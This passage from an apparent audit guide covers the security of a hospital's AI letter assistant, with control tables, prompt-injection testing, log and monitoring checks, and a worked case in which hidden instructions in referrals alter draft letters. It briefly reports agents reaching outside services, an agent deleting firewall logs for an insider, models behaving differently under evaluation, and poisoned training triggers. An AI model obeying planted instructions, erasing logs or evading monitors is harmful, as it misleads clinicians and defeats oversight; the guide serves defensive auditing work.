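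An attacker who replaces a model may also replace the hash published beside it, but would have to steal the maker's private key to forge a signature. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, publishes a tool that verifies a model's signature with a single command, so an auditor can repeat the check. The test with the altered byte matters because some software may run the check and then ignore the result.

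People cannot inspect a model's weights for tampering, so they need to verify where the file came from (Google, 2025). A valid signature identifies who signed the model, but it doesn't show whether the model behaves well. Coalition for Secure AI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* describes a more advanced level of signing that also tracks a model's links to the models and other components it depends on, which is useful when a supplier has adapted another company's model. Regardless of the signature, UK NCSC and CISA advise organisations to treat an imported model as untrusted code, scan it and run it in isolation.

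Access to weights can also affect patient privacy. Kressel and colleagues argue that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume that the model now contains that information. If the hospital trained a model on patient letters, it would have to protect the new weights as carefully as the letters and keep them off less secure test machines.

### Test environments, tools and attacks

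| Question | Control | Evidence to demand | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anything in the test environment reach the outside? | Isolation | Network rules and a list of every service the environment can reach | Try to reach an outside server that the auditor controls, directly and through each shared service | Any connection succeeds |
| Does somebody stop a test that goes wrong? | Monitoring and alerts | Alerts, duty rosters and response times | Trigger a harmless forbidden action without warning the staff on duty | No alert arrives, or nobody pauses the test within the agreed time |
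| What can the system do with its tools and passwords? | Least privilege, with a check at every use | A table of permissions and a list of accounts | Send forbidden commands straight to the tools; withdraw a user's permission during a session | Any forbidden command works |
| Have people independent of the builders attacked the whole system? | Attack testing | A report with the version, methods, attempts, time and untested parts | Repeat a sample of the attacks and add new ones | The harm exceeds the agreed limit, or the testers left out an important part |
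| Can anyone obtain private data they should not see? | Permission checks on every search; deletion | Access rules and results of leakage tests | Search the index as different users; delete a letter and search for it again | An unauthorised or deleted passage comes back |

UK NCSC and CISA want organisations to separate environments that hold sensitive code or data, in research and development as well as in use. AI teams have a particular reason to do this because, as OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* notes, they usually need real data to train a model, whereas other developers can often work with fake data. The hospital may therefore have real letters on a test server with weaker passwords than the live system. The isolation test has to include shared services because OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through one.

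Under the same guidelines, an organisation should monitor its system's behaviour and train staff to respond to AI incidents. An unannounced test checks both, but the auditor should get written permission and tell one senior manager. That manager can intervene if the staff on duty start to shut down something important.

For questions about tools, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the most useful guide. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In one of its examples, an organisation checks an agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker who later compromises a minor tool can then use the agent's excessive permissions to approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent gave the commands. The auditor should therefore withdraw a permission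 during a session to see whether the system rechecks permissions, and check whether the log identifies the person behind each command.

OWASP AI Exchange describes a test that sends commands straight to the tools, bypassing the model. A model may refuse a forbidden command because its instructions tell it to, but an attacker might get it to ignore them. The test shows whether the software would block the command even if the model didn't.

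OWASP AI Exchange's procedure for testing prompt injection has nine steps. Testers collect known attacks, adapt them to the system and choose a way to detect whether each one succeeds. They send the attacks through the same filters as real messages and vary the wording. If the system reads outside material, they also hide some attacks in documents. They run every attack several times on the version that users will get, then judge how serious the harm is and decide whether the system passes. They repeat the test before each deployment, at a minimum.

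The procedure is good, but a team could use it to make its own results look better than they are. In the first step, testers set aside attacks whose risk the organisation would accept, so the auditor should ask for a list of those attacks and the name of whoever accepted the risk. A successful attack can also count as a pass if it triggers an alert and the response limits the damage. This is reasonable only if someone has timed the response in practice.

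The joint guidelines require security evaluation before release but, unlike the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for application providers, do not call for independent testers. For a low-risk tool, colleagues from another department may be independent enough, provided they do not report to the person responsible for the release date.

Private data can leak from the documents the system searches or from what the model learned in training. For documents, OWASP AI Exchange recommends searching the index directly with different users' credentials. If the index returns a passage the user isn't allowed to see, the system fails the test even if the model then leaves it out of its answer, because the data have already left the protected area. For training data, testers can use membership inference to try to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. The hospital needs this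 test only if the model's training data included its patients' records.

An assistant can leak data even without an attacker. A doctor may ask it for a summary for a patient's family and get one that includes a line from another patient's letter. The auditor should test ordinary tasks like this one and check what the assistant read as well as what it wrote.

### Suppliers, rollback and the decision

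| Question | Control | Evidence to demand | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What has the supplier shown, and for which version? | Checks on suppliers | Test reports, the scope of certificates and the contract | Match each report with the version in use; repeat some of the supplier's tests | The reports cover another version or product, and the customer has no tests of its own |
| Can the team return to the last good version? | Rollback | Saved versions of every component and a record of a rehearsal | Have the team do it while the auditor times them | A component is missing, or the return takes longer than agreed |
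| Who can refuse release, and who accepts the remaining risks? | A formal release decision | The signed decision and a list of accepted risks, with owners and expiry dates | Submit a trial release with one failed test | The release goes through, or a known risk has no signature |

All three questions have a basis in published guidance. UK NCSC and CISA call for evaluating an outside model provider's security and for being able to restore a "known good state" after a compromise. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to ask for the results of rollback tests and for acceptance criteria that cover upgrades as well as new systems. It also advises them to review how security measurements affect deployment decisions.

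### Four answers from the hospital

The hospital's evidence on tool permissions is a clear pass. The assistant can search letters, open one, save a draft and send a draft to a colleague for review. These four tools and the six staff roles make 24 combinations, of which the hospital allows 15 and forbids nine. The auditor sent a command for each combination directly to the software that controls the tools. The 15 allowed commands worked and the nine forbidden ones failed. The software also blocked all 20 commands to send a draft outside the hospital group. When the auditor withdrew a nurse's permission during a session, her next command failed. The log recorded which member of staff made each request.

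The pass is convincing because the auditor tried every combination. It applies only to the current permissions, so a fifth tool would need its own test.

The hospital has a rollback policy but no working control to carry it out. The board approved a sensible rule that the IT team must be able to restore the previous version within an hour, but the team has never rehearsed doing so. When the auditor asked for the version from two weeks earlier, the team restored the application's code in 12 minutes. It then found that nobody had saved the old instructions to the model and that the supplier had withdrawn the old model. The team gave up after five hours.

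Breier and colleagues cite a checklist that separately covers whether a control is present, whether it works without errors, whether it achieves the policy's aim, and whether staff follow the procedure. The hospital's rollback fails the first check because the hospital has only a policy for it. The release could still go ahead if the hospital can switch the assistant off within minutes and clinicians can go back to the old search tool. The team would still need a list of the drafts the faulty version wrote.

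The hospital's attack test provides little evidence that the assistant is secure. The assistant's developers used an automated tool to send the model 500 hostile prompts, and none succeeded. But the prompts were only 25 different attacks, each worded 20 ways, and even if 25 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 11%. The tool sent every prompt as a chat message, so the developers never tested an instruction hidden in a referral. The model also had no access to letters or tools during the test.

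The choice of software may have encouraged this mistake. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* explains that PyRIT, a popular program for automated red-teaming, does not itself model permissions or tool use. Any permissions in such a test are simulated, so a test that finds no problems does not show that the real permissions work. The auditor should record the question as unanswered. A failure would be unfair because no attack succeeded, but a pass would hide that nobody has attacked the assistant.

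The system cannot be released because it failed the private-data test. The auditor chose 60 letters that only named teams may read and searched the index for each one from five accounts that lacked permission to read it. Seven of the 300 searches returned passages from the letters. The model declined to display the passage in five of those seven cases, but the system still fails the test.

All seven passages came from letters that the hospital had restricted after building the index. The index had copied each letter's permissions once and never updated them. The assistant could pass the test of its tools and still leak because the tool software correctly checked whether a nurse could search, but not which letters the search returned.

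The agreed limit was zero. The UK NCSC and CISA advise organisations to treat AI security risks as critical where a compromise could leak sensitive information. The team has to make the index check current permissions on every search. The auditor should then repeat the test with different letters, restricting one and searching for it a minute later.

### What a customer cannot check alone

Kressel and colleagues observe that most organisations will acquire models with "little or no method of determining the risks" of running them. The hospital has the same problem with everything on the supplier's servers.

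| What the hospital cannot see | Contract term | Its own test | Restriction if evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the training data came from | A description of the sources and notice of any known poisoning | Try the model on the hospital's own tasks, with and without suspicious phrases | Staff approve every action |
| Who can copy the supplier's weights | An outside assessment of access, and prompt notice of theft | None | The supplier may not train on hospital data |
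| How well the supplier isolates and monitors its test environments | A ban on hospital data in those environments, and notice of incidents | None | Remove names and other identifying details before sending text |
| Which version of the model is running | Fixed version numbers and notice before changes | Repeat a fixed set of questions and compare the answers | Offer only functions whose results staff can check |
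| Whether an old version will remain available | At least 90 days' access after an update | Rehearse the return | Keep the old search tool running |

The hospital's own tests are weakest at detecting tampered training data, because a secret phrase that triggers harmful behaviour could be almost anything. The hospital has no useful way to test the supplier's weights and test environments. It has to rely on evidence from the supplier, and should check which exact version and period that evidence covers, what the assessor left out, and who paid for the assessment.

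Suppose the supplier sends an attack report on version 3.1 of its model, but the hospital uses version 3.2. The auditor can ask for 50 of the attacks and repeat them on 3.2 through the hospital's assistant. If the results are similar, the report still provides some evidence about the new version. If they are much worse, the update weakened the model or the assistant's design is at fault, and the hospital should find out which before release.

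Some gaps in evidence matter more than others. Stolen weights would help an attacker, but they would not contain patient letters unless the supplier had trained on those letters. The hospital should therefore press hardest for a contract that forbids such training and limits how long the supplier keeps the hospital's text. It could more easily accept a lack of detail about the supplier's access list.

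The joint guidelines call for suppliers to take responsibility for the security of those further down the supply chain and to explain any risk they pass on, since customers often lack the visibility or expertise to judge these risks. The guidelines also call for versioned access to models, previews of changes, and good audit logs at no extra charge. The hospital can ask for each of these in the contract, along with permission to attack the assistant during tests.

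A large supplier may refuse to change its standard contract for a group of four hospitals. If it agrees, the new terms give the hospital earlier notice of a breach and a claim for compensation, but they do not prevent one. If the supplier offers neither evidence nor terms, the hospital can still limit the harm from a breach by restricting what the assistant reads and does, or it can choose another supplier.

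ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a much stricter limit, that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this would rule out an assistant that searches patient letters and acts through tools. There are good reasons for the advice, including that security tools for agents are immature and that models may behave differently under evaluation. But it would exclude uses where staff check every result and the alternative is a tired doctor searching hundreds of pages by hand. The hospital may reasonably depart from the advice if it prevents the assistant from sending anything on its own, but it should record the departure as a risk that someone has accepted.

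### Refusing release and accepting risk

The joint guidelines do not give anyone the power to refuse a release, so each organisation has to choose someone who can. That person should understand the evidence and should not lose a bonus or a promotion if the project is late. At the hospital, the head of information security can refuse a release and reports to the chief executive, not to the IT director who runs the project. Only the chief executive can overrule a refusal, and must do so in writing with a copy to the board.

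A rule like this may be written down but not enforced. Past refusals are good evidence that it works, but a hospital on its first AI release will not have any. The auditor can instead submit a trial release with one failed test and see whether the software or a person stops it. The same rule should apply to pilots. If the hospital had applied it two months earlier, its 40 clinicians would not have used an index that ignored changes in permissions.

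According to Kressel and colleagues, an organisation can accept, transfer or ignore the risk that remains after its controls, or manage it in other ways such as insurance or contingency plans. Ignoring a known risk should count as a failure in an audit, because nobody has taken responsibility for it. Insurance that covers a hospital's costs after a leak does not restore patients' privacy.

The person who accepts a risk should have the authority and budget to reduce it, which usually excludes the project manager. The statement they sign also has to name a specific risk. "We accept the residual risks of AI" is too vague to show later whether the signer knew about the index.

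At the hospital, the head of information security refuses release because of the seven passages. The team repairs the index, and the new test shows no leak. Two outside specialists then spend eight days attacking the whole assistant. They hide instructions in 60 invented referrals, and in four cases the draft letter recommends the sender's private clinic. They obtain no private data. The supplier agrees to keep old versions of the model for 90 days, and the team completes a rollback in 40 minutes.

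The medical director accepts the remaining problem in these words:

*A hidden instruction in a referral can change the advice in a draft letter. It did so in 4 of 60 attempts. The assistant will mark all text based on outside documents, and a clinician must approve each letter before it leaves the hospital. I accept this risk for one hospital and 300 staff until 30 June, or until the supplier changes the model, whichever comes first.*

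The statement sets the conditions for ending the acceptance. The acceptance also depends on clinicians reading the drafts carefully, and an attack test cannot establish that they do. The hospital could check this before release by giving clinicians 20 altered drafts, without telling them which ones are wrong, and counting how many they approve.

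## Questions to ask after release

The hospital group's assistant has now been in use for three months by 300 staff at one hospital. The evidence that justified its release describes the system as it was on 1 March. Since then, the IT team has changed the assistant's instructions, staff have moved between departments, and the supplier has kept working on its service. In June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, warned company boards that "it is not enough to have controls" and that leaders must be confident the controls will work in a real incident.

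Ten questions test whether they would. As before release, the auditor and the hospital should agree on the limits before anyone looks at the records. (The hospital's results are again invented.)

### Logs and planted events

| Question | Control | Evidence to demand | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the team reconstruct an incident from the logs, and for how long afterwards? | Logging | Log entries, the retention rule and a list of who can delete entries | Reconstruct one request from the first week and one from the last; try to delete an entry from the assistant's own account | A step is missing, or the deletion works |
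| Does monitoring catch planted test events, and how fast? | Monitoring and alerts | Alert settings, and the times of alerts and decisions | Plant several kinds of harmless event at different hours | The team misses more events of any kind than agreed, or responds too late |

HITRUST, an organisation that certifies information security, lists six items for an AI system's log: the exact input, its date and time, the user's account, where the request came from, the exact output and the version of the model. The hospital also needs to know which letters the assistant opened, which commands it gave to its tools and who approved the result.

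The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) gives a similar list in its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC advises against relying on a model's written reasoning as a record, because it may not match the steps the model took. The reasoning can still give early warning, as OpenAI concluded after the attack on Hugging Face. A hospital can therefore scan the reasoning for signs of trouble but rely on recorded actions to establish what happened.

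The attempt to delete an entry comes from an example by ASD's ACSC and its partners, in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete logs, which the insider lacks, so it deletes the evidence. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review every request to delete them.

The retention period depends on how late the hospital might discover an incident. OpenAI disclosed its agents' 26 May activity only in August, after a search of its records. The hospital keeps the full text of requests and drafts for 90 days. It keeps a shorter record for a year, showing who made each request, which letters the assistant opened and what it did. After 90 days, an investigator could still tell which patients a leak affected, but not exactly what the assistant wrote about them.

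The auditor tests the monitoring by planting 12 events, all involving fictional patients. The team catches nine, or 75%, but the detection rate varies widely among the three kinds of event.

| Planted event | Caught | Longest time until someone responded |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden command to a tool | 4 of 4 | 6 minutes |
| One account opens 150 letters in ten minutes | 4 of 4 | 5 hours, on a Sunday night |
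| Referral with a hidden instruction | 1 of 4 | 40 minutes |

Catching four events out of four is encouraging but weak evidence, since a monitor that catches only 47% of such events would still catch four in a row about 5% of the time. If the hospital plants a few events every month and catches 30 in a row, it can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of events of that kind. The events have to vary, or the staff will learn to recognise the auditor's tests.

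### Changes, permissions and suppliers

| Question | Control | Evidence to demand | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes trigger a retest, and did each retest take place? | Change control | The list of triggers, the change register and test results | Draw changes at random; compare the register with what ran | A change went live without its retest, or is not in the register |
| Have permissions grown? | Access reviews | The permission tables at release and now, with approvals | Compare the tables; try every added permission | An addition has no approval or no current purpose |
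| Does the supplier give notice before its service changes? | Contract terms and the hospital's own checks | Notices, release notes and their dates | Repeat a fixed set of questions and compare the answers | Behaviour changed without notice |
| Do the accepted risks still meet their conditions? | Expiry dates and conditions | Signed acceptances | Check each condition on the live system | An acceptance has expired, or a condition no longer holds |

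AIUC lists many changes that should prompt a reassessment, including a new model version, different safety settings, new data sources and tools, wider permissions, a change of hosting and a new group of users. An incident or a newly discovered threat should also prompt one, even if the system has not changed. AIUC prefers to retest only what a change affects, provided the organisation can demonstrate that the rest is unaffected.

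That condition is hard to meet with a language model, because adding one sentence to its instructions can change its answers on unrelated subjects. The hospital therefore runs a fixed set of 200 questions every Monday and after every change, and adds other tests depending on what changed.

| Change | Additional retest |
|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions | 20 attacks from the test before release |
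| New model version | All attack and leakage tests |
| New tool | Every combination of tool and staff role, and attacks that try to misuse the tool |
| New source of documents | Permission checks on the index, and instructions hidden in the new documents |
| Supplier update without a new version number | All attack tests, if the answers to the fixed questions differ |
| New attack published elsewhere | That attack, in several variations |

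Permissions tend to grow because people ask for access when they need it and rarely ask for it to be removed. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend logging every change of privilege, auditing regularly for drift, and comparing the register of approved agents with the agents that are running. The hospital allowed 15 of the 24 combinations of tool and role at release and now allows 17. The medical director approved one of the additions. The other let ward clerks open letters during a staff shortage in April, and nobody withdrew it afterwards, so the hospital fails this question.

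### Response and retirement

| Question | Control | Evidence to demand | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens when someone reports a vulnerability? | A reporting channel with an owner | Reports, replies and decisions, with dates | Send in a report from outside | Nobody able to judge it replies within the agreed time |
| Has the team rehearsed an incident that involves the model? | Incident plan | Notes of the exercise and proof of repairs | Run an exercise with a case the team has not seen | Nobody knows who decides, or the team cannot find which patients the incident affected |
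| How long does it take to disable a tool or withdraw the model? | Emergency shutdown and a fallback | Timed rehearsals | Do it outside office hours, then send the tool a command | It takes longer than agreed, or the tool still obeys |
| Are retired models, data and accounts really gone? | Retirement procedure | Deletion records and cancelled credentials | Try an old password; search servers and backups | The password works, or a copy turns up |

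Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system may not know whom to tell. The NIST study *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes one workshop participant who was still unclear where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw. A hospital should accept both kinds of report at one address and sort them itself.

Flaws in the supplier's service also need attention. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to request suppliers' security notices and records of the customer's response. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) also requires customers to confirm that a supplier's fix addresses the risk in their own use. For example, a new filter for chat messages would not protect the hospital from instructions hidden in referrals.

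The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants incident plans to cover AI agents failing, being misused or getting out of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A rehearsal about a stolen laptop would not prepare the hospital for that, so the auditor gives the team a case in which referrals from one practice have contained a hidden instruction for two weeks and some of the altered letters have reached patients. The team has to find the letters, decide whether to switch off drafting, preserve the evidence, contact the supplier and tell the patients. It finds the letters within an hour but spends the next two hours working out who is allowed to switch off drafting.

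In August 2026 the NCSC also advised organisations to keep an emergency shutdown so they can rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, as reported in CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The advice is interim and formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The hospital's limit for disabling a tool is 15 minutes. The team needs four minutes on a Tuesday morning but 70 minutes on a Sunday night, when nobody on duty has the right password. A shutdown also needs a fallback, which for the clinicians is the old search tool.

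The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* warns of "lingering access" when organisations fail to retire agents securely. At the hospital, the auditor finds a copy of the pilot's document index, which ignored changes in permissions, on a test server. The team repaired the live index before release but forgot the copy. The account that searches it still works, so anyone with that account can read passages from restricted letters.

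### Ten changes out of forty

To judge operating effectiveness, the auditor needs evidence from the whole period. The hospital's register lists 40 changes to the model or its instructions between 1 March and 31 May. The auditor numbers them and draws ten with a random number generator. The team may not choose the changes or replace an awkward one.

The auditor follows each change from the register to the decision. Who asked for it, and which retest did the rules require? Did the test finish before the change went live, and what was the result? Who approved the change after seeing that result? The auditor also checks the logs to confirm that the team tested the version that ran.

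Three of the ten changes the auditor sampled had no retest. The rule requires a retest for every change, so the control failed, and a larger sample cannot change that. The best estimate is that 12 of the quarter's 40 changes lacked a retest, but the sample establishes only that the number is between 3 and 33.

| Changes sampled | Changes without a retest | 95% confidence interval for all 40 |
|---|---|---|
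| 10 | 3 | 4 to 24 |
| 20 | 6 | 7 to 19 |
| 40 | 12 | Exactly 12 |

The last two rows show what the auditor would learn if the same proportion failed in a larger sample. A larger sample could also show why retests are missing. In two of the three cases, a developer had marked the change "minor wording" and skipped the test. If most of the other failures have the same cause, the hospital can fix the problem by no longer letting developers decide when to skip the test.

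The auditor cannot conclude that the untested changes did any harm, or that the same share went untested in other quarters. With only 40 changes, the sensible next step is to check the remaining 30, because the team needs a complete list of untested changes to test them now. Even if all ten sampled changes had passed, the auditor could have ruled out only the possibility that ten or more of the 40 were untested, with 95% confidence.

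Sampling saves more work with alerts, because the hospital had 1,380 in the quarter. The auditor draws 30 and finds that staff investigated 26 and recorded why they closed them. The alert system worked, but the other four belong to a batch of 212 that one employee closed within a minute without deciding whether any needed investigation.

The auditor also checks the register for missing changes by looking up every set of instructions that appears in the logs, and finds an entry for each.

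### The supplier's silent update

On 7 May the supplier replaced the part of its service that shortens long documents before the model reads them. The model's version number stayed at 3.2, and the supplier sent no notice. From then on, the assistant often left out the mark that shows clinicians which text came from an outside document.

The auditor discovers this in June through the planted referrals. One of them changes the advice in a draft letter, and the draft has no mark. The auditor then repeats the 60 referrals from the pre-release test. Now 20 of the 60 drafts lack the mark, and hidden instructions alter 13 drafts, up from four. If the true rate of altered drafts had not changed, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

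| Question | Did it reveal the update? |
|---|---|
| Planted events | Yes: an altered draft had no mark |
| Accepted risks | Yes: the medical director had accepted the risk on condition that the assistant marks outside text |
| Supplier's notice | Only after someone compared the marks in the answers to the fixed questions |
| Logs | No: every entry showed version 3.2 |
| Retests after changes | No: the update was not in the hospital's register |
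| Permissions | No: the update did not affect them |
| Vulnerability reports | No: nobody had reported a missing mark |
| Rehearsal, shutdown and retirement | No: these test the hospital's procedures |

The Monday questions should have exposed the problem on 11 May, because the saved answers include the marks up to 4 May and often lack them afterwards. But the program that compares the answers checked only medical facts, so it reported no difference for four weeks.

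The hospital did not learn of the update from its logs, but it can use them to see how many drafts were affected. Since 7 May the assistant has written 1,140 drafts that used outside documents, and 371 of them lack the mark. Staff compare each of the 371 with its source, which takes about 31 hours at five minutes each, and find no hidden instructions. If the hospital had logged only times and version numbers, staff would have had to check all 1,140.

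The supplier replies, reasonably, that the contract requires notice only of changes to "the model", and that it changed something else. The medical director's acceptance has the same weakness, since it expires only when the supplier "changes the model". AIUC's list of material changes, which includes routing, retrieval and safety settings, would be a better basis for both documents.

The hospital stops the assistant from drafting letters based on outside documents while the team repairs the mark, because going back to an earlier model version would not undo the update. The team has ordinary software add the mark instead of instructing the model to do it, so a later change in the model's behaviour can't remove it. Hidden instructions still alter about three times as many drafts as before the update, so the medical director has to decide again whether to accept that risk.

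### Quarterly retesting and AIUC-1

AIUC-1, AIUC's certification standard for AI agents, requires companies to have expert third parties test an agent's use of tools at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. The testers check whether the agent takes unauthorised actions, reaches restricted information or makes decisions outside its intended scope. Schellman, one of the audit firms, says that the auditor examines the company's controls and AIUC carries out the technical evaluations.

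KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to obtain the certificate, for an agent platform called aIQ Capture. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests, which covered false statements and unsuitable content as well as prompt injection. A buyer interested in security should therefore ask how many of the tests were attacks and how many attempts each attack involved.

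Desai also reports a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls. The combination makes sense because a Type 2 SOC 2 report covers how controls operated over a period, while quarterly attacks test how the agent behaves. A Type 1 report covers only the controls' design on one date.

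Even quarterly tests can be slow to catch a change. If outside testers had examined the hospital's assistant on 1 April and 1 July, they could not have noticed the May update until 55 days after it happened. They would also have tested only one of the many versions that ran during the quarter. The hospital's weekly questions are faster and cheaper, but outsiders bring new attacks and have no stake in the project, so a hospital that can afford both should use both.

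Buyers should also consider who controls the process. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests and accredits the auditors. The company being examined chooses its auditor and which agent to submit. None of this makes the results wrong, but buyers should check which agent the certificate covers.

How often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing are still open questions, according to NIST (2026). At the hospital, the IT team does the monitoring daily, and the auditor checks whether that monitoring would detect something important.

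### The cost in privacy and false alarms

A complete log of the hospital's assistant is a second collection of patient data. It contains the questions doctors typed and the letters the assistant drafted, and an intruder might find it easier to search than the original records. Removing names is not enough to make the log anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that times and details of activity can help a third party identify a user. In a hospital, the ward, the hour and a rare diagnosis may together identify a patient.

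The draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, calls for a balance between the depth of logging and its effects on privacy and performance, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*. The hospital can reduce the privacy risk by recording a letter's reference number instead of copying its text, provided it keeps every version of the letter. It can also give only two investigators access to the full logs and record each time they open them. Limiting access matters to staff too, because the logs show how many letters each doctor finishes in a day. If managers use the logs to judge performance, doctors may turn to tools that the hospital can't monitor.

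False alarms take time to check. Staff make about 3,000 requests a day, and the monitor flags 0.5% of them, or 15. At ten minutes each, these alerts take two and a half hours a day. If only three of the quarter's 1,380 alerts concerned real problems, that is one in 460, which helps to explain why someone closed 212 at once.

The hospital could raise the threshold so that the monitor flags only 0.1% of requests, or three a day. It could then use planted events to check whether the team misses more. If the team still catches nine of 12, the hospital has probably lost little, though 12 events are too few to be sure. If the team catches five, the hospital needs a better monitor or more staff.

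### Models on customers' own machines

The supplier can monitor the hospital's requests because the model runs on the supplier's servers. A builder that lets customers download a model can't see an attack on a customer's copy, misuse by the customer, or whether anyone has installed a correction, and it can't withdraw the model. Participants in NIST's workshops said it is difficult to track what happens to such models, which people may adapt and pass on to others.

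If the hospital ran the model itself, it could log everything, and no supplier could suddenly change the service. But it would have to learn about new flaws and repair them without help. The hospital already has this problem with the small free model that turns letters into numbers so they can be searched. Its makers don't know the hospital uses it, so they can't send a warning. The auditor should ask when the model's named owner last checked for security notices and what the owner did about them.

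Staff may also use AI services that the hospital hasn't approved. Rao and colleagues report that organisations struggle to know who uses which systems, particularly on personal devices. The hospital can block such services on its own network and computers, but it can't see what a doctor types into a personal phone. It can set a clear rule, explain to staff the danger to patients, and make the approved assistant good enough that doctors have little reason to use other services.
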